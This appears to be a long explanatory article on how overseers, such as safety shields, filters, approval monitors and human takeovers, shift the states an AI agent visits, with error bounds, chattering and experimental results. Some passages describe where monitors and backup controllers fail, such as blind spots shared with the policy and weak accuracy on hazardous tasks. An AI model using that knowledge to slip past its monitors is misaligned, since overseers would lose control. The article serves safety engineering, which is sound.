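# Distribution shift created when an overseer overrides an agent's actions

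## What changes when an overseer overrides an action?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action, and then faces the resulting situation. Developers often run agents under an overseer, a person or automatic system that checks the agent's actions as it runs and can stop or change them. For example, a warehouse robot may have a collision-avoidance module that changes its path to avoid people, and a coding agent may have a second model that approves or refuses each command. An override can prevent a particular harm, but it also leaves the agent in a situation that it might never have reached alone and that its training may have prepared it for badly. Distribution shift is the general machine learning term for a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use.

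An agent's state is its situation at one step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone's state is the grid square it occupies, its actions are the four compass directions, and wind sometimes pushes it into a neighbouring square. For a language-model agent working on a computer, the state includes the files and windows in front of it and the whole history of the task so far. The agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An agent can learn its policy through reinforcement learning, where it tries actions and collects rewards, or through behaviour cloning, where it learns to copy an expert's recorded actions.

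An overseer includes a monitor, which evaluates whether an action or a state is acceptable. For automatic overseers, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) adds a fallback policy and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies. *Q-OIL* (2026) models a human overseer similarly, with one function for when the person steps in and another for what the person then does. Engineers usually call an automatic overseer a shield if the agent chooses among discrete actions, and a safety filter if the agent sets continuous quantities such as speed.

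The proposed action is the one the policy chooses, and the executed action is the one that happens. An override is any step where the two differ.

### Four forms of override

An overseer can act before the agent chooses, by removing unsafe actions from those available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this preemptive shielding and illustrates it with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the shield removes the "open" action once the level passes 93 litres. The agent never proposes a forbidden action here, but the case still belongs with other overrides because the executed action differs from the one the policy would have picked if every action had been available.

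Replacement comes after the choice. The shield lets a safe proposal through and substitutes another action for an unsafe one. If the agent supplies a ranking of actions, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues takes the highest-ranked safe one. The method works even on a finished policy that has no information about the shield, which makes it easy to bolt on late. In continuous control the substitute is often the safe action closest to the proposal, a variant that *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls projection. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use a filter of this type on a robot arm. At each control step it solves a small optimisation problem:

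minimise ½‖b − a‖² over b, subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here a is the proposed action, b is the executed action, and h is the safety margin between the arm's hand and an obstacle. ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under b, and α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The arm may approach the obstacle, but its allowed approach speed falls to zero as the margin shrinks to zero.

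With language-model agents, overseers commonly block the action and ask for another. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests this on agents that operate a desktop computer. When the monitor refuses an action, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a new action from the same screen. After three refused proposals, the run ends and counts as a failure. In the coding-agent system of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the agent receives the refusal in place of the command's output, with a reason and an instruction to choose something safer instead of retrying the same operation in another form. A block leaves the machine unchanged but adds a refusal to the task history, which is part of a language-model agent's state.

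The remaining form is a takeover, in which a person or a backup controller acts for several steps before handing control back. *Recovery RL* (2020) switches from the task policy to a separate recovery policy whenever a learned risk estimate signals danger, and the recovery policy steers back towards safer regions. For takeovers by a human, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) distinguishes human-gated systems, in which the expert decides when to take over, from robot-gated ones, in which the agent hands over control by its own criterion. A takeover can move the agent a long way because it consists of several actions in a row that the agent did not choose.

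### Why the later states differ

A policy's visited-state distribution describes how often each state turns up when the policy runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines it as the average of the state distributions at each step, (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H) / H. Here d₁ is the distribution at the first step, d₂ is the distribution after the policy has chosen its first action, and the horizon H is the number of steps in a run. Because the policy's earlier actions affect which states it sees later, a policy trained on an expert's states already faces different ones when it runs alone.

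An overseer adds another influence on the same chain. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy proposes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. Without an overseer, the chance of moving from s to s′ is

Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

Now let O(b | s, a) be the probability that the overseer executes b when the policy has proposed a. The chance becomes

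Σₐ Σ_b π(a | s) · O(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, b)

The policy π and the environment T are the same in both expressions. Only O is new, and it can change the probabilities of the next state wherever it alters an action. The difference carries forward because the policy proposes its next action from the new state. In *CrossSafe* (2026), for example, a robot's controller proposes an action 25 times a second, and after every override it plans again from the state the safe action left it in. The resulting distribution depends on the policy, the filter and the environment together, and Huang and colleagues conclude that developers generally cannot match it directly when they collect training data.

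(There are other ways to write the same thing. O can merge with T into a single "filtered environment", and *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) has a formal model in which one function maps the policy and the state to the executed action.)

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) define a distributional shift as a change in one of five mechanisms: the starting states, the observations, the way the policy's actions are implemented, the environment's dynamics or the rewards. Under this definition, a change in visited states is only an effect of a shift. Their examples of implementation changes include lower numerical precision and different hardware, but an overseer switched on after training seems to fit the same category, since it alters executed actions and leaves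 the learned parameters alone. None of the studies they mapped tested implementation changes. Here, distribution shift has its more common meaning, the difference between the states met in use and those in the training data, whatever the cause.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that a change of control policy alters how often each state occurs, but not the probability of each sensor reading in a given state. Similarly, an override need not change what the agent observes in any one state, but the shift in how often states occur is enough to cause harm.

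### An invented example: two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal through corridor C or by a detour, D. The numbers that follow are made up. In training, 98% of runs pass through C and 2% through D, and the two routes are equally long. The finished policy makes an error on 1% of its steps in C and on 20% of its steps in D, where it has had little practice. Its average error rate over the training runs is

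0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%

which looks respectable. Then an overseer closes C, perhaps because people are working there. At the junction the robot still proposes to enter C, and the overseer sends it into D.

All runs now use D, which is 50 times as common as it was in training. The robot is no worse in either corridor than before, but its overall error rate is now 20%. If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of ten steps without one falls from 90% in C (0.99¹⁰) to 11% in D (0.8¹⁰). This takes only one override per run, and the policy chooses every action after the junction, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of the shift they cause. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because real errors are often dependent and one can lead to the next. Ross and colleagues, among others, have proved error bounds that address this problem.

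### Overrides that lead back to familiar states

An override can also reduce errors through the same mechanism. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up in D while C is open, an overseer that turns it round cuts its error rate from 20% to 1%.

Researchers have built correctors that steer a robot back towards states covered by its training data. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) estimates how densely the training data cover the robot's current state and moves the robot towards denser regions. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses the policy's internal representation of images to measure how far the current camera view is from the nearest expert demonstration. When the distance passes a threshold, it adjusts the action so that the predicted next state is closer to the demonstrations. On a real robot that had to thread a belt around two pulleys, this raised the success rate from 55% to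 75% over 40 trials. The method corrects only small, local deviations and needs the original demonstrations for comparison. Moving towards familiar states also doesn't guarantee safety, since a familiar corridor may have people in it.

A safety filter can sometimes prevent collisions while keeping the robot close to the states in its demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to keep a simulated arm clear of a moving object. One filter pushed the arm off its intended path, and the other slowed or stopped it along that path. Averaged over three tasks, the arm succeeded in 4% of runs with the pushing filter and about 70% with the braking filter. Braking worked partly because the policy received images and joint angles but no explicit velocities, so a slow or stationary arm looked much like an arm in the demonstrations.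 But Huang and colleagues point out that if the obstacle stays on the path, the robot has to go round it and then leaves the demonstrated states.

### The policy's shift and the monitor's shift

The monitor can also face a distribution shift, because it judges the same states and its own data may fit them better or worse than the policy's does. Suppose, in the corridor example, that the developers tuned the monitor on recordings of an older robot that used C and D equally. Closing C raises the share of D from 2% to 100% relative to the policy's data, but only from 50% to 100% relative to the monitor's. The policy would then be acting in unfamiliar states, but the monitor would still judge its actions fairly reliably. With other recordings, the reverse could easily be true. In the worst case, the two share a blind spot, so the policy errs most where the monitor misses the most errors.

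A monitor's score can depend greatly on the states it judges, as Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's results show. Their best monitor correctly classified all 49 actions from ordinary desktop tasks. On 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, no monitor scored above 0.48 on macro-F1, which averages performance across the possible labels and has a maximum of 1. The perfect score on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of good judgment, because all 49 actions were acceptable and a monitor that approved everything would have done as well. The shift also came from altering the tasks and involved no overrides.

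Some shields compute their verdicts from a formal model of the environment instead of learning from data. Their accuracy in a state depends on whether the model is right about that state, not on how often the state occurs, and overrides may lead to states where nobody has checked the model. Backup controllers have a similar weakness. *SafeExplorer* (2026) notes that testing a recovery controller from randomly chosen starting positions covers only the states its designer samples, while the learning agent may hand over control in others, including some in which the robot lies face down.

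### Overseers in training and at deployment

Whether an override leads to unfamiliar states depends on which states the agent saw in training, and therefore on whether the overseer was already active then. The overseer can be active or inactive in training and in deployment, which gives four combinations.

| Overseer in training? | Overseer at deployment? | Consequence for the policy |
|---|---|---|
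| No | No | No overrides; any shift has another cause |
| No | Yes | Overrides lead to states that training may have covered thinly |
| Yes | No | The policy can reach states that overrides kept out of its training |
| Yes | Yes | Training includes the aftermath of overrides; the shift is small if the overseer behaves the same way in both |

The corridor robot belongs in the second row. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this deployment-only pattern as simple, but notes that the policy may never internalise safety. The same applies to any policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations and then fitted with a filter.

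The problem is reversed when agents train with an overseer but are deployed without one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) studies this case in a group of simulated agents whose safety filter is eventually removed. While the filter is on, the agents rarely enter the dangerous states in which they would most need to know what to do. The training procedure therefore generates such states artificially, close to walls, obstacles or other agents, and teaches the policy how the filter responds in them.

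When the overseer is present in both training and deployment, the policy experiences the consequences of overrides while it can still learn from them. For this reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in both phases. The policy may come to depend on the filter, which *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) does not consider a problem as long as the filter stays on. However, the overseer's behavior must also stay the same. If an operator tightens the monitor's threshold after training, or replaces a patient human overseer with one who intervenes sooner, the agent may still end up in states it rarely encountered in training.

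## Why can one override lead to many later errors?

The corridor calculation assumed that errors are independent. When one error leads to others, the total number of errors can grow much faster than the length of the run. Researchers first worked this out for behaviour cloning without an overseer, where the policy's own mistakes lead it astray.

### How a cloned policy's mistakes accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon. Let e be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. For simplicity, take e to be the same at every step, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and e still applies.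 The chance of at least one mistake by step t is therefore at most

e + e + … + e = te

because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. From the first mistake onwards, the argument assumes the worst. The policy is lost and pays 1 more than the expert on every step until the end. Adding up the steps gives a total extra cost of at most

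e + 2e + … + He = eH(H + 1)/2 ≤ H²e

The total also can't exceed H, since no step costs more than 1.

With an error rate of 0.1% and a run of 100 steps, the chance that the agent has strayed by the end is at most 10%, and the extra cost is at most about 5. If each mistake cost one unit and had no further effect, the extra cost would be 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the bound on the extra cost to about 20, four times as much.

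Ross and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often ended up right against one and stayed stuck, because it had no example to copy from there. More demonstrations didn't help, because the planner never got into that position. In a racing game, extra laps by a human expert also didn't reduce how often the clone fell off the track, because most of the laps were very similar.

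Ross and Bagnell's example proves only that quadratic growth is possible at a given error rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an actual learner can solve the example perfectly after one demonstration. The paper then constructs harder tasks. For any learner given N demonstrations, there is a task with S states and H steps on which it falls short of the expert by SH²/N, up to a constant factor, even if it can query the expert as it goes. In these tasks, a learner that reaches an unseen state doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads.

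### What an override adds

An override can take the agent off its trained path without any mistake by the policy. Suppose the overseer overrides each step with probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one override by step t is

1 − (1 − p)^t

With p = 2% and t = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Ross and colleagues use the same expression for training runs in which an expert takes over at random steps. They show that the distributions of visited states with and without the expert differ by at most 2(1 − (1 − p)^H), where 0 means the distributions are identical and 2 means they don't overlap. With p = 2% and H = 50, this limit is 1.27.

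Real overrides tend to cluster, because one hazard can trigger several in a row. An override rate of 2% means an average of one override per 50-step run. If overrides were independent, about 64% of runs would contain at least one, but with clustering, 5% of runs could contain 20 each and the rest none. Without independence, the general upper limit on the share of runs affected is the number of steps times the override rate (tp), which is 100% here and therefore useless. A developer who wants to know how many runs are affected has to count them.

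The chance that a mistake or an override has taken the agent off the expert's path by step t is at most t(e + p), so the extra cost over H steps is at most (e + p)H(H + 1)/2. For a 50-step run with e = 0.1%, this bound is 1.3 without overrides and 26.8 with p = 2%, out of a possible 50.

p should count only the overrides where the executed action differs from the expert's, because only these add to the bound. An override that replaces a mistaken action with the expert's keeps the agent on the path and prevents the errors that would have followed. In the overrides that do count, the policy often proposed what it was trained to do, as when the corridor robot proposes its usual route and finds it closed. More demonstrations of the usual route would lower e but would not make these overrides less frequent.

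### Why a low average error is weak evidence about rare states

The bound above assumes the agent never recovers after it leaves the path. The policy's low average error in training doesn't justify a more optimistic bound, because the policy can still have a very high error rate in states that make up little of the data.

Suppose a region of states holds a share m of the training data, and the policy's error rate there is r. The region contributes m × r to the average error e, and the other regions can't contribute less than zero. So m × r ≤ e, which gives

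r ≤ e/m

In the corridor example, the average error was 1.38% and the detour D held 2% of the data. Someone who knew only these two figures could not rule out an error rate in D as high as 1.38% / 2% = 69%, which would happen if the policy made no errors in C. The example set the true rate in D at 20%.

The limit on a region's error rate rises as its share of the data falls. With the same average error, the limit is 2.8% for a region with half the data and 13.8% for one with a tenth. At a share of 1.38% or below, the limit is 100%, so the average gives no information about the region's error rate. If overrides always send the robot to the far end of D, the relevant share is that of the far end, which may be much smaller than 2%. Measuring the error rate separately in the states that follow overrides avoids the problem, provided there are enough such states to test.

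### When errors stay small

These figures describe worst cases. The H²e bound assumes that the policy never recovers from a mistake and incurs the maximum loss at every later step. The e/m bound assumes that all the errors fall in the rare region. In practice, a policy may generalise well to states it has rarely seen, and many mistakes are harmless. In both bounds, e is the true error rate on the expert's states, which can be higher than the rate a developer measures on the training examples.

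Recoverability changes the picture most. Ross and colleagues define a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They prove that the extra cost is at most

uHe

where e is now the error rate on the states the policy itself visits. If the expert can return to normal within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to the horizon. For H = 100, e = 0.1% and u = 5, the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 from H²e. If one wrong action sends a vehicle over a cliff, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears.

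A forgiving task isn't enough, because u describes what an expert could do. An expert could easily have freed Mario from the obstacle, but the clone had never learned how. The result therefore requires the agent to make few errors in the states that follow mistakes, and behaviour cloning doesn't measure that error rate. Similarly, each override adds at most u if the expert could repair its effects, so the extra cost is at most uH(e + p), where e is the error rate on the states the agent visits with the overseer active.

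Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, use the sum te to explain why recovery matters. The sum is close to the true probability of being off course only if mistakes accumulate. If the agent soon returns to the expert's path, an early mistake doesn't leave it off course later. To plan a way back, the learner must know where actions lead. With that knowledge, the best achievable growth in error falls from H² to H^(3/2), a tenfold reduction for H = 100 steps, ignoring constants.

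When an override leads back to familiar states, the e/m bound on the error rate there is low. Corridor C held 98% of the robot's training data, so its error rate there could be at most 1.38% / 98%, or about 1.4%.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell count each action as right or wrong. A robot arm's commands are real numbers, and a learned policy may never reproduce the expert's numbers exactly. Its error rate can then be 100% even if every error is tiny, which makes the H²e bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures errors by their size instead and proves that small ones can grow exponentially with the horizon.

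In one constructed family of tasks, a learner can achieve a small error on the states the expert visits. But for any learner of a certain type, there is a task in the family where the error is larger when the learned policy is acting, by a factor proportional to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The factor can grow only up to a ceiling, which depends on how sharply the policy's output can change between nearby states.

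The result applies to a learner that sees only demonstrations and doesn't know the environment's dynamics. Its policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same amount of randomness in every state. The result holds even though the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both with no control and under the expert's control.

The proof uses two environments that look identical in the expert's demonstrations but need opposite responses to a push in one direction. Simchowitz and colleagues also give a one-dimensional version, in which the agent's deviation x changes according to

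xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the agent's action (unrelated to the recovery cost u above), ρ is a known number greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. If the policy responds in proportion to the deviation, with uₜ = kxₜ, each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on ξ. For any k, at least one of these multipliers has an absolute value of at least ρ. If ρ = 1.1, a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to at least 117 millimetres after 50 steps in one of the two environments.

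This simple version is unstable without control. In the full proof, both environments are stable and doing nothing would be safe, but a policy that did nothing would fail to match the expert in the demonstrated states. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but it performed worse in use. Random actions did better than every learned policy.

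If the environment itself can be unstable, the factor becomes 2^H and applies to any method that learns from demonstrations alone, provided the state has enough dimensions. But if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, the error bound for cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. A learner that knows the dynamics can also avoid exponential growth by considering only policies that keep the environment stable.

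These theorems concern deviations caused by the learner's own imprecision, but an override can start the same process from a much larger deviation. A safety filter might move an arm 5 centimetres to avoid a person, when the policy's own errors are fractions of a millimetre. If the policy and the environment are stable together, the deviation shrinks; at 10% per step, 5 centimetres becomes 0.6 centimetres after 20 steps. If they are unstable together, the deviation grows, and ordinary demonstrations may not show which is the case. The effect of an error also depends on the low-level controller. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) defines an index of how strongly past action errors add up to position errors. The index depends on the controller's gains, which set how hard the motors correct a deviation. Two arms with different gains could therefore drift by different amounts after equally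 large action errors.

The 1.05^H result does not apply to many current robot policies because they use action chunking, which means they predict several actions at once and carry them out without taking a new observation in between. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, chunking avoided the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both chunking and more varied data as remedies.

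In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. They conclude that much of chunking's benefit comes from acting on older observations, which reduces compounding error and fits the delays in human behaviour. An override in the middle of a chunk could cause problems, because the remaining actions were chosen for a state the robot is no longer in.

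### Milder dependence on the horizon

For discrete actions, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra reached a more favourable result than H² in 2024. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise it as follows. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, and has n demonstrations. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the extra cost is on the order of

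H · log|Π| / n

and if the expert's choices are random, it is on the order of H · √(log|Π| / n). Since the maximum cost of a run is H, the loss as a fraction of that maximum does not depend on the horizon at all.

The learner has to train with log-loss, which is higher when the learner gave less probability to the expert's action. Minimising log-loss over whole demonstrations finds the policy that makes those complete demonstrations most likely. The analysis can therefore bound the probability that a run departs from the expert at all, instead of bounding the error at each step and adding up those bounds.

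This is compatible with the H²e bound. A longer demonstration also contains more examples, so if one rule applies at every step, the error rate e falls roughly in proportion to 1/H and cancels one factor of H. In the hard tasks of Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), the expert's rule can change from step to step. A longer run then adds more to learn as well as more data, so e doesn't fall with H and the bound again grows with H².

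Later work has narrowed the conditions under which the milder result holds. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the learner can represent the expert exactly. That assumption fails, for example, if the expert uses the whole history and the policy sees only the current state. They give cases where the best available policy is within ε² of the expert, by a standard measure of distance between distributions of whole runs, but log-loss training finds a policy whose distance from the expert grows like ε²H. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 500 steps, the distance rises from 0.001 to about 0.5, ignoring constants. Their analysis covers language models, since predicting the next token of a text is a form of behaviour cloning. No training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid growth of this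 order in the worst case.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that it requires matching the expert's actions in a sense that is unattainable when a deterministic expert chooses real numbers. Cao and Xie study a common workaround, rounding each action to one of a finite set of values. They prove that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually between nearby states. If the actions change gradually but their probabilities don't, the effect can still grow exponentially.

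These favourable results all compare the expert's runs with runs in which the policy's own actions are carried out. An overseer introduced only at deployment replaces some of those actions, so the guarantees do not apply, even if the policy would rarely deviate from the expert on its own. They can apply if the demonstrations include the same overseer and its overrides, because the overseer can then be treated as part of the environment.

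## What happens when the overseer is added only at deployment?

Suppose a developer trains a drone to follow a moving target, then deploys it with a safety filter that confines it to a zone the target sometimes leaves. Following the target always earned reward in training, so when the target leaves the zone, the policy proposes to follow it, and the filter substitutes an action that keeps the drone inside. That action may push the drone back a little. Another step towards the target is then safe, so the filter allows it, and the drone soon returns to the edge. The policy again proposes to cross, because its parameters no longer change and it never learned in training that crossing would fail.

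### Chattering

Engineers call the resulting oscillation chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) describe it in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* as the system's input switching between the controller's command, when that is safe, and the filter's correction, when it is not. They produced it on a small quadrotor whose reference path swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter confined the drone to 0.75 metres. At each step, the filter used a model of the drone to check whether a safe path would still exist after the proposed command. If not, it made the smallest change to the command that would keep a safe path available.

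Near the edge, the drone swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 centimetres. With the filter, a measure of how abruptly the commands changed rose from 2.59 to 30.26. The controller in this test was a conventional one that used no learning, but learned controllers also chattered when balancing a pole on a simulated cart. Chattering therefore happens because the controller doesn't account for the filter, whether or not the controller was learned. Chattering can also undermine safety, because the filter's model of the drone may be inaccurate for rapid command changes that nobody tested when fitting the model.

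The filter can reduce chattering by looking further ahead. The ordinary version minimises only the next correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum over the next M steps:

Σⱼ w(j) · ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1

Here π(xⱼ) is the command the controller would propose j steps from now, uⱼ is the command the filter would execute, and the weight w(j) shrinks with distance into the future. With M = 10, the swings fell to 3.6 centimetres and the abruptness measure to 6.18. The filter intervened earlier and more gently. It made corrections on 194 of 497 steps instead of 76, but the largest correction fell by about a third. Looking further ahead took 60% more computing time in simulation. The method also has to query the controller about future states, so the controller can't be a human operator.

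### Agents that get stuck

Chattering can continue indefinitely. If the policy, the filter and the environment are all deterministic and depend only on the current state, an agent that returns to an earlier state will repeat everything that followed. Only random variation or an outside change can break the loop.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal square in a small grid, then put four new obstacles across its route. Without a shield, the agent ran into an obstacle. With a shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop", it halted in front of the obstacles and stayed there, because the trained policy proposed the same blocked move at every step.

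Another shield looks for a better substitute when the policy's next moves are unsafe, by recalculating the value of nearby moves in a simulation that includes the shield's own corrections. In tests with a prediction horizon of zero, the agent was still circling the same few squares after 30 steps. The shield could move it away from the obstacles, but as soon as the trained policy's move was safe again, that policy took over and led it back. With a horizon of one step, the agent found a new shortest route to the goal. Over several starting squares, its runs averaged 6% longer than the best possible, because the shield makes occasional random moves to break loops.

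Both the obstacles and the shield were new at deployment, so the shield did not cause the original problem. With the shield, the agent failed to finish instead of colliding.

### The cost for a drone

*Safety Filtering While Training*, by the same three researchers as the chattering study, measures how much performance a policy loses when a safety filter is added only at deployment. They trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure-eight in five seconds using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward at each of 250 steps was exp(−2d²), where d is the drone's distance in metres from its target position. Perfect tracking would score 250 in total, and a constant error of half a metre would score about 152. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so a policy that tracked the whole course accurately would violate them.

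They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness of commands with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
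| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty lost 22 points when the filter came on. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the filter kept the policy from reaching the outer edge of the course. But the best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 under the same limits, so about 14 of the 22 points were avoidable. The scores have standard deviations of 14 to 17 points. Much of that spread may come from different starting points, but five seeds are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

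The policies trained with the filter also lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and their training flights began only from states where the filter could find a safe path. Those safe starts improved the final scores too, so the filter alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

The policy trained with a correction penalty of 1 scored only 31.2 without its filter. With a penalty of 10, the average score was 210.7 with or without the filter, though scores without it varied widely. Every version sometimes broke the limits when it flew without the filter.

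The gap was larger on a real drone. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and flew each five times with the filter on. Out of a possible 375, the policy trained without the filter scored 263.5 and the one trained with it scored 316.1, which is 20% higher, compared with 7% in simulation. They suggest that the filter was more conservative on the real drone and so created a larger distribution shift. Its model matched the real drone less closely than the simulated one, so it had to keep a wider safety margin.

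A much simpler method is to train without the filter and deduct a fixed penalty at every step on which the drone breaks a limit. The best policy trained this way scored 210.3 in simulation and 311.7 on the real drone, which closed 73% and 92% of the gap between the unpenalised policy and the best one trained with the filter. With the penalty, the policy learns where the limits are and pushes against them less once the filter is added. The loss from switching on the filter fell from 22 points with no penalty to 12 with a penalty of 0.1, and to 8 with a penalty of 1.

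The penalty needs tuning, however. In simulation, the best value was 0.1, while a penalty of 1 did no better than none and larger ones stopped the training from converging. On the real drone, a penalty of 1 worked well and was the only one tried. A penalty also takes effect only after the drone has broken a limit. The policy with a penalty of 0.1 broke a limit on 67% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% with the filter. Such violations could wreck a real drone. They matter little in a simulator, where training without the filter was also about four times as fast per step.

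### Early and late shields on five control problems

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared early and late shields on a wider range of tasks. Their agents had to cross a finish line before a deadline, keep a ball bouncing, drive close behind another car without crashing, hold a converter's output voltage steady, and keep the oil in a tank between two levels.

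To build each shield, the researchers divided the possible states into small cells and simulated every action from sample points in each cell. They then worked out which actions could keep the system safe indefinitely, whatever the environment did. Sampling can miss a dangerous outcome, so the shields have no formal guarantee. However, the final versions allowed no violations in extensive tests with random actions.

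Brorholt and colleagues compared agents that could choose only from the shield's safe actions throughout training with agents that trained freely and received the shield afterwards. The second group trained with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for violations. The researchers trained each version ten times and evaluated each trained agent on 1,000 runs. Overall, the agents trained under the shield had lower costs than those that received it late. Agents with no shield and a low penalty had the lowest costs but were unsafe. Higher penalties made them safer but did not rule out violations.

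Brorholt and colleagues explain the difference by what each agent optimises. An agent trained under the shield looks for the best strategy the shield allows, while an agent trained without it may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. A car might learn to drive so close to the one in front that the shield has to intervene repeatedly, and the rest of its strategy may make little sense once the shield forbids part of it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training under the shield loses no long-run performance compared with the best safe policy.

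A late shield often has several safe actions to choose from, so a better choice of replacement might recover some of the loss. Brorholt and colleagues tested this on the car-following task:

| How the shield chooses a replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the agent's own ranking | 11,493 | 14.55 |
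| Shield present from the start of training | 6,912 | n/a |

The best rule for a shield added only at deployment lowered the cost by about 600, which closed 14% of the gap to the agent trained with the shield. It also needed the most interventions, while the rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost. Using the agent's own ranking did slightly worse than choosing at random, perhaps because the agent had learned that ranking without the shield, so it didn't account for later overrides.

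In Jin and colleagues' grid, by contrast, a good replacement action fully restored task performance, probably because the agent needed help only to get around the obstacles and its trained route to the goal still worked after that. In the car-following task, the shield can choose good actions when it intervenes, but between interventions the policy still drives as it learned to without the shield.

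### When a late overseer does little harm

An overseer that rarely acts can't change the average result much, and a developer can put a limit on the loss before deployment. The developer runs the policy alone in simulation while the overseer only records what it would have done. Let q be the share of runs with at least one action that the overseer would have overridden. In all the other runs, switching it on changes nothing. If every run scores between 0 and R, the average score can therefore fall by at most

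q × R

With q = 2% and R = 250, the loss is at most 5 points. This bound holds only if the simulated runs resemble those in deployment. It is also not useful for a task like the figure-eight, where a policy that tracks well will reach the limits on almost every flight.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) limits the loss by the size of the changes instead of their frequency. It considers the total reward with a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The loss is at most

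√2 · γ · A · √δ / (1 − γ)²

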